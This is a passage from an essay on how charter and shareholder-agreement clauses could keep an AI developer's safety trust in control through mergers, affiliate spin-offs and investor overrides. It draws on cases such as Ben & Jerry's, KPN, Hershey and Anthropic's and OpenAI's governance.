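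Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that developers might divide their research spending among several companies. If D and E each spend $600 million, the group spends $1.2 billion but neither company reaches $1 billion, and the sample wording has no clause about affiliates. They answer that the law already has ways to deal with such tactics, including the doctrine for holding parent companies liable, a labour-law test for integrated businesses and banking law's tests of common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that bad-faith evasion would be obvious.

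That argument is persuasive about secret evasion, but an open split can still be lawful. Making a parent liable usually takes a lawsuit, and a group that divided its research for ordinary business reasons hasn't acted in bad faith. Banking law's approach is more promising because it writes common control into the rules from the start. SB 53's affiliate clause does the same for revenue, and adding a similar clause to the $1 billion test would cover D and E without requiring proof of motive.

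Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried by the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies too small for the law to cover. They admit they have no very good answer, though they maintain that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. A reorganisation can create the same problem without any technical progress. N, the company that bought D's model, may have a small budget and no research staff, so a spending test would miss it, as SB 53 probably does. A law that applied to anyone operating a sufficiently powerful model would cover N, but it would also burden some of the small companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare.

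## How can a safeguard be written to survive a reorganisation?

AI safety laws can put duties on E, the sister company that trains the next model, but they give Developer D's trust no say in what E does. Anyone who wants the trust to have that say has to write it into D's own documents early, while the founder still needs their money or votes.

If D's founder, investors and trust could start again, they would put the clauses below in D's charter and in an agreement that all of them sign. The clauses are deliberately short, and a lawyer would have to define many of their terms.

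### Votes and events

The first clause is a look-through rule:

> A person holds every vote in D that the person can cast or direct, through any number of companies. Whoever controls a company holds all the votes it can cast.

This covers a new parent, a chain of half-owned companies and a sale of F, the founder's personal company. The difficulty is finding out who is at the top of the chain. D knows the names on its share register, but not who is behind a foreign investment fund. British public companies have a legal right to ask who is behind a shareholding, and a court can restrict the shares of a holder who doesn't answer. D's charter could suspend the votes of a holder who doesn't answer.

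The rule needs a list of events to go with it:

> D and its parents need the trust's consent to merge, convert, divide, issue shares or change any share's votes if doing so would newly give anyone more than 30% of D's votes or reduce the trust's power.

The list is long because courts read these clauses literally. Avatex's shareholders got a vote on its merger only because their clause mentioned mergers.

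The words "less power than before" are meant to cover changes in which no shares change hands. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's charter as it stood before the listing. The charter allowed decisions listed in a separate contract with investors to require approval from either 61% of the directors or one particular investor-backed director. The trust's four of seven seats made up only 57% of the board. Because the contract was private, outsiders couldn't tell how much power that majority gave the trust.

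The clause would slow every funding round. D could exempt share issues that change no one's share of the vote by more than five percentage points, as long as it counts all issues from the past two years together. Otherwise the founder could stay under the limit by splitting one large issue into ten small ones.

The founder's exemption should be narrow:

> The founder may hold up to 35% of the votes while alive, working full-time for D and in control of any company that holds the founder's shares. Nobody can inherit or buy this exemption.

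The founder could keep the original 30 votes but couldn't reach 81% without the trust's consent. In a loan contract, the provision about death would let the bank demand its money just as D had lost its leader. A grace period of six months would give the heirs time to sell shares, though D might have an unapproved controller in the meantime.

### Models, chips and staff

None of these clauses covers E, which can build the next model without anyone's votes changing. For that, the trust's rights have to follow the work:

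> An affiliate of D must give the trust the same rights that the trust has in D before the affiliate trains an advanced model or receives D's weights, D's computing contracts or ten of D's senior researchers. Any company that becomes D's parent must also give the trust these rights.

D's charter can't impose duties on other companies, so H, the holding company, has to agree to this. Delaware law lets D secure that agreement by restricting in its charter who may receive its shares. The restriction binds shares already issued only if their holders agree to it or vote for it, so D should adopt it before issuing most of its shares. Nobody could then take more than 30% of D's shares without signing the trust's agreement, and H would have to sign before the other shareholders could swap their shares for H's.

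This is the most expensive clause for the founder and investors. If a large technology company bought D, it would have to give D's trust a majority of the board at every subsidiary that trained advanced models, and few buyers would accept that. A milder version would give the trust only the right to block a model's release, which a buyer might tolerate.

Limits on D itself can back this up:

> Despite any exception elsewhere, D may not sell its weights, license them exclusively or let anyone else hold a copy without the trust's consent.

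The opening words are there because J.Crew combined several exceptions to move its brand. The clause would still let customers use D's models over the internet, but the trust would have to approve a cloud company before that company could run the models on its own machines.

Staff are harder to restrict. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a researcher shouldn't need a trust's permission to change jobs. The earlier clause avoids this problem by putting the duty on the affiliate that receives the researchers. It would need a rule for people who officially stay at D but work for E.

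### Consent and enforcement

A right to notice is a weak substitute for a right to consent. Fried and Reiter report that Anthropic's trust was entitled to only five days' notice of certain major transactions. That is enough time to replace a few directors if the trustees already have candidates, but not enough to find them. OpenAI's 21-day notice clause gives an attorney general more time, but no veto.

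A consent clause for D might be:

> Neither D nor anyone who controls it may take a listed step without the trust's written consent. If the trust has full information and at least three trustees but doesn't answer within 30 days, it counts as having consented.

The phrase "anyone who controls it" is based on the experience of Ben & Jerry's. Its board could block certain actions "by the CEO", but Unilever, the owner, itself transferred the Hebrew-language trademarks to the Israeli licensee.

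Anyone who can refuse consent can also bargain over it. Fried and Reiter accuse the Ben & Jerry's directors of using this power to obtain money for causes they favoured. D's agreement could forbid the trust from accepting anything in return for its consent, but the trust could still ask for safety conditions.

The trust also needs to be able to go to court:

> The trust may enforce these clauses. If it doesn't act within 14 days of a breach, a named university may enforce them. D must keep $20 million in an account that only the trust and the university can use, and must show them anything a director could see.

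Under the Ben & Jerry's merger agreement, a breach was deemed to cause irreparable damage and entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order, but Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's. An enforcer also shouldn't depend on annual payments from the company it may have to sue. By 2025, Ben & Jerry's was giving about $5 million a year to its charitable foundation. Unilever stopped the payments that June, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight.

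D would have $20 million that it couldn't spend on research, and two outside bodies would see its secrets. The university might sue too readily or, more likely, decide that suing isn't worth the trouble. Public officials are an alternative, but Fried and Reiter cite Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita's observation that attorneys general are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofit directors.

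The last clause is for moves that nobody has thought of:

> If a step has the purpose or likely effect of reducing the trust's say over the group's most capable model, the trust has the rights it would have had without that step.

Delaware's courts usually accept whatever legal structure a company chooses, as Roche's purchase of BioVeris showed. Under an anti-avoidance clause, they would also consider the result. The word "effect" makes this clause powerful because the trust wouldn't have to prove the founder's intent. But it could also let the trust claim rights in a promising start-up that H bought for ordinary business reasons, if the start-up later overtook D. Buyers and lenders would struggle to know in advance what was allowed, so D might have to pay higher interest.

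### Does this stop E?

With all these clauses in place, the founder's original plan no longer works. H must sign the agreement at Step 1, the founder needs consent for extra votes at Step 2, and E must give the trust the same rights before it trains anything at Step 3. The look-through rule and the founder's cap have no effect at Step 3. The protection there comes almost entirely from the clause on affiliates, which works only because H signed the agreement.

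The founder still has other options.

| How the next model gets made | What the trust can do |
|---|---|
| H owns 25% of a joint venture and unrelated investors own the rest | Refuse transfers of D's weights and computing contracts. It has no clear rights if the venture starts afresh, because it isn't an affiliate |
| The founder resigns and starts a rival with new investors | Nothing, unless the rival takes something that belongs to D |
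| A company outside the group buys ordinary access to D's model and trains on its answers | Ask D's board to enforce its terms of use |
| H breaks the agreement and E releases the model before a court rules | Seek damages or rights in E, but the release can't be undone |
| D goes bankrupt | Object, though the court can usually approve a sale of the weights anyway |

If the threshold were lowered so that "affiliate" included any company in which H owned 20%, the trust would also have a claim to rights in the joint venture. But the other investors wouldn't have signed anything, so in practice H could only promise not to invest unless they accepted those rights. H would then lose some good investments that had nothing to do with avoiding the trust.

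The founder's resignation is the hardest case because it doesn't require a reorganisation, and no reasonable clause can make a founder stay. The trust would keep full control over a developer whose best people had left, as nearly happened to OpenAI's board in 2023.

### Locks that companies outside AI have used

Some of these ideas have a longer history in other industries.

Steward-owned companies keep control with people involved in the business and prevent them from selling it for personal gain. Some use a veto share, which lets an outside foundation block a sale or a change to these rules but not run the company. Ecosia, a German search engine that funds tree planting, gave such a share to the Purpose Foundation in 2018, and Ecosia's owners gave up the right to sell the company or take its profits. The arrangement has lasted, but it has faced little pressure because Ecosia has no investors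 waiting for a return.

Two larger companies that Fried and Reiter discuss also have no outside investors who could lose money when the mission comes first. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity without control rights, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. At Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, a trust holds all the voting shares and a nonprofit holds the rest.

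Dutch protective foundations have been tested against real bidders. A listed company gives a friendly foundation an option to buy a large block of preference shares, which the foundation can use to outvote a hostile bidder. In 2013 the Mexican telecoms group América Móvil, which already owned almost 30% of the Dutch operator KPN, planned to bid for the rest. KPN's foundation exercised its option and got nearly half the votes. América Móvil dropped the bid that October, and KPN later cancelled the foundation's shares.

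The KPN foundation could act when it judged that the company was in danger. It didn't have to show that a defined event had occurred, so América Móvil had no trigger to avoid. D's trust could ask for a similar option over votes in H. This would be a strong defence against changes to H's charter, but it wouldn't help against a joint venture, and shareholders would lose out. KPN's shareholders lost the chance to sell at the price América Móvil had proposed.

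A golden share gives a government a veto over some of a company's decisions. The US government got one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. It covers plant closures, moving production abroad, and changes to the company's name and headquarters. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the government objected. This is the closest precedent for a clause that follows the work, because the veto applies to what happens in the factories whoever owns the company. But D's trust would not have government backing, and even a government's golden share can fail in court. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's share in BAA, the airport operator, because it restricted the free movement of capital.

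The UK's community interest companies have an asset lock, which stops them transferring assets for less than full market value, except to another body with a similar lock or for the benefit of the community. The lock has a better enforcer than most private agreements, because a public regulator can sue in the company's name and remove directors. But it protects the assets' value and doesn't determine who owns them. HCT Group, a social enterprise, ran London bus routes through a community interest company called CT Plus. In 2022, when the group was in financial trouble, the commercial operator Stagecoach took over its London bus operations. The founder similarly only needs D to sell its weights to E, and an asset lock would allow that at a fair price.

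### Should investors be able to overrule a trust?

Most of the clauses above make a trust harder to get around, but Fried and Reiter worry about a trust that investors can't get rid of. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people like D's trustees, who choose their own successors and can put a mission ahead of investors' profits. Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little, because investors, business partners and staff with shares all put pressure on them. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, harming both the investors and their own cause. An override like Anthropic's, which let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust, would limit how far the guardians could go.

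The evidence comes from two companies. After Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the West Bank, at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The directors' stand also backfired, because Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. At OpenAI, the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman nearly destroyed the company, and some of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

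These outcomes are well documented, but their causes are less clear. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but acknowledge that it also published disappointing results. The headline of the news story they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also infer that safety concerns were at least part of the reason for Altman's dismissal, but Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. If the review was right, the episode is weaker evidence of the dangers of pursuing a mission. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

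Neither company's investors had an override, so these cases can't show how well one works. Anthropic's investors did have one, and the company has had no such crisis, but Fried and Reiter list several other possible explanations and acknowledge that they don't know which is right. Their claim that an override reduces the risk therefore rests on an argument about incentives, which is fairly good because trustees who can lose their positions will probably avoid decisions that nearly all investors consider unreasonable.

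The opposing view is that this is the flaw in an override. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic for never having shown that its trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A trust that can act only with investors' approval adds little protection when safety costs them most.

Suppose D's trust wants to withhold a model. The delay would cost shareholders $50 billion and prevent expected harm of $500 billion to the world. If shareholders would suffer 2% of that harm, the delay saves them $10 billion:

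2% × $500 billion = $10 billion

Shareholders who care only about money would use the override, because accepting the delay would cost them $50 billion and save them only $10 billion. If the delay cost them $5 billion, they would leave the trust alone. So shareholders are most likely to use the override when caution costs them a lot, even if it is worth ten times as much to everyone else.

Fried and Reiter reply that investors probably wouldn't use the override if humanity were really in danger, and that public criticism or fear of government action might stop them if they wanted to. This argument is also untested. It is weakest when people disagree about how dangerous a model is, which they are likely to do before anything has gone wrong. But the trust's estimate of $500 billion could be badly wrong too, and without an override nobody could correct it.

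The two sides are partly answering different questions. Fried and Reiter are most persuasive as advisers to investors. They accept that an override would substantially weaken a trust's ability to protect society, and say they don't know whether it is good for society that OpenAI's investors lack an override. They also argue that restraint at one or two developers achieves little if rivals take up the projects they abandon, which should worry supporters of strong trusts.

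Fried and Reiter's argument may no longer apply to Anthropic. They expected a public listing to dilute the founders and make it easier for other investors to act, but the founders may now dominate the override.

*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) supports neither side completely. It draws five lessons from the OpenAI crisis. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), the first is that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. That counts against giving either group an override. The second is that the profit motive will be hard to contain even with creative structures. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift", and Tallarita wrote that no corporate planner had yet found a watertight way to prevent it.

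That judgement was based largely on one dramatic case. OpenAI's safety committee has since delayed two models without any reported resistance, which is modest evidence that a structure can work, at least when the cost is bearable. Tallarita returned to the subject in November 2026. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, he and Frazier (2026) discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

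For D, a delay could separate the power to remove bad trustees from the power to release a particular model:

> Holders of 85% of the shares may vote to replace the trustees. The vote takes effect after 12 months, and for another 12 months the new trustees may not release a model that the old ones withheld.

Investors could remove reckless trustees, but not in time to rush out the disputed model. In a fast-moving industry, a two-year delay might make that model worthless, so investors would demand either a higher return for accepting this clause or a shorter delay.

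### The danger of locking in the wrong people

A safeguard that keeps out a hostile buyer also protects whoever already controls the company. D's 30% limit would make it hard for anyone to buy the company and replace a bad founder. Extra votes protect founders even more. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic when it was preparing its listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. In the model by Bebchuk and colleagues, a controller with 2% of the equity would accept a loss to the company of up to $49 for every extra dollar of private benefit. Anthropic's founders have less incentive to accept such losses because they have to act together and own more between them, but other shareholders can't outvote them.

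Trustees can also become entrenched. According to an analysis in Lawfare, nonprofit boards usually choose their own successors and lack even the limited checks that shareholder votes and lawsuits provide. They might also be too cautious and delay large benefits from AI, according to the same analysis. Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that relying on Anthropic's five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Fixed terms, and an outside body that chooses some of the trustees, would reduce that risk, although that body could also choose badly.

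Good evidence shows that preventing a change of control can be expensive. A charitable trust that supports a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey, with roughly 80% of the votes. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they might sell, and the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who thought a sale would hurt the local community, obtained a court order against it. The trustees gave up and the price fell to $65. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust itself. Their estimate was based on share prices and didn't include what the town would have lost in a sale.

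No comparable study exists for AI developers, but their recent history shows the kinds of deals a strict lock might block. SpaceX added a second merger to its purchase of xAI for tax reasons. OpenAI said it restructured because it needed ordinary shares to raise money. D might also want to move its weights to a separate subsidiary with better security, and the clause on weights would cover that move even though it made the weights safer.

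Two developers might need to combine for safety reasons. In its 2018 charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. An absolute ban on moving weights and staff would prevent D from doing the same, but a consent clause would let the trust approve it.
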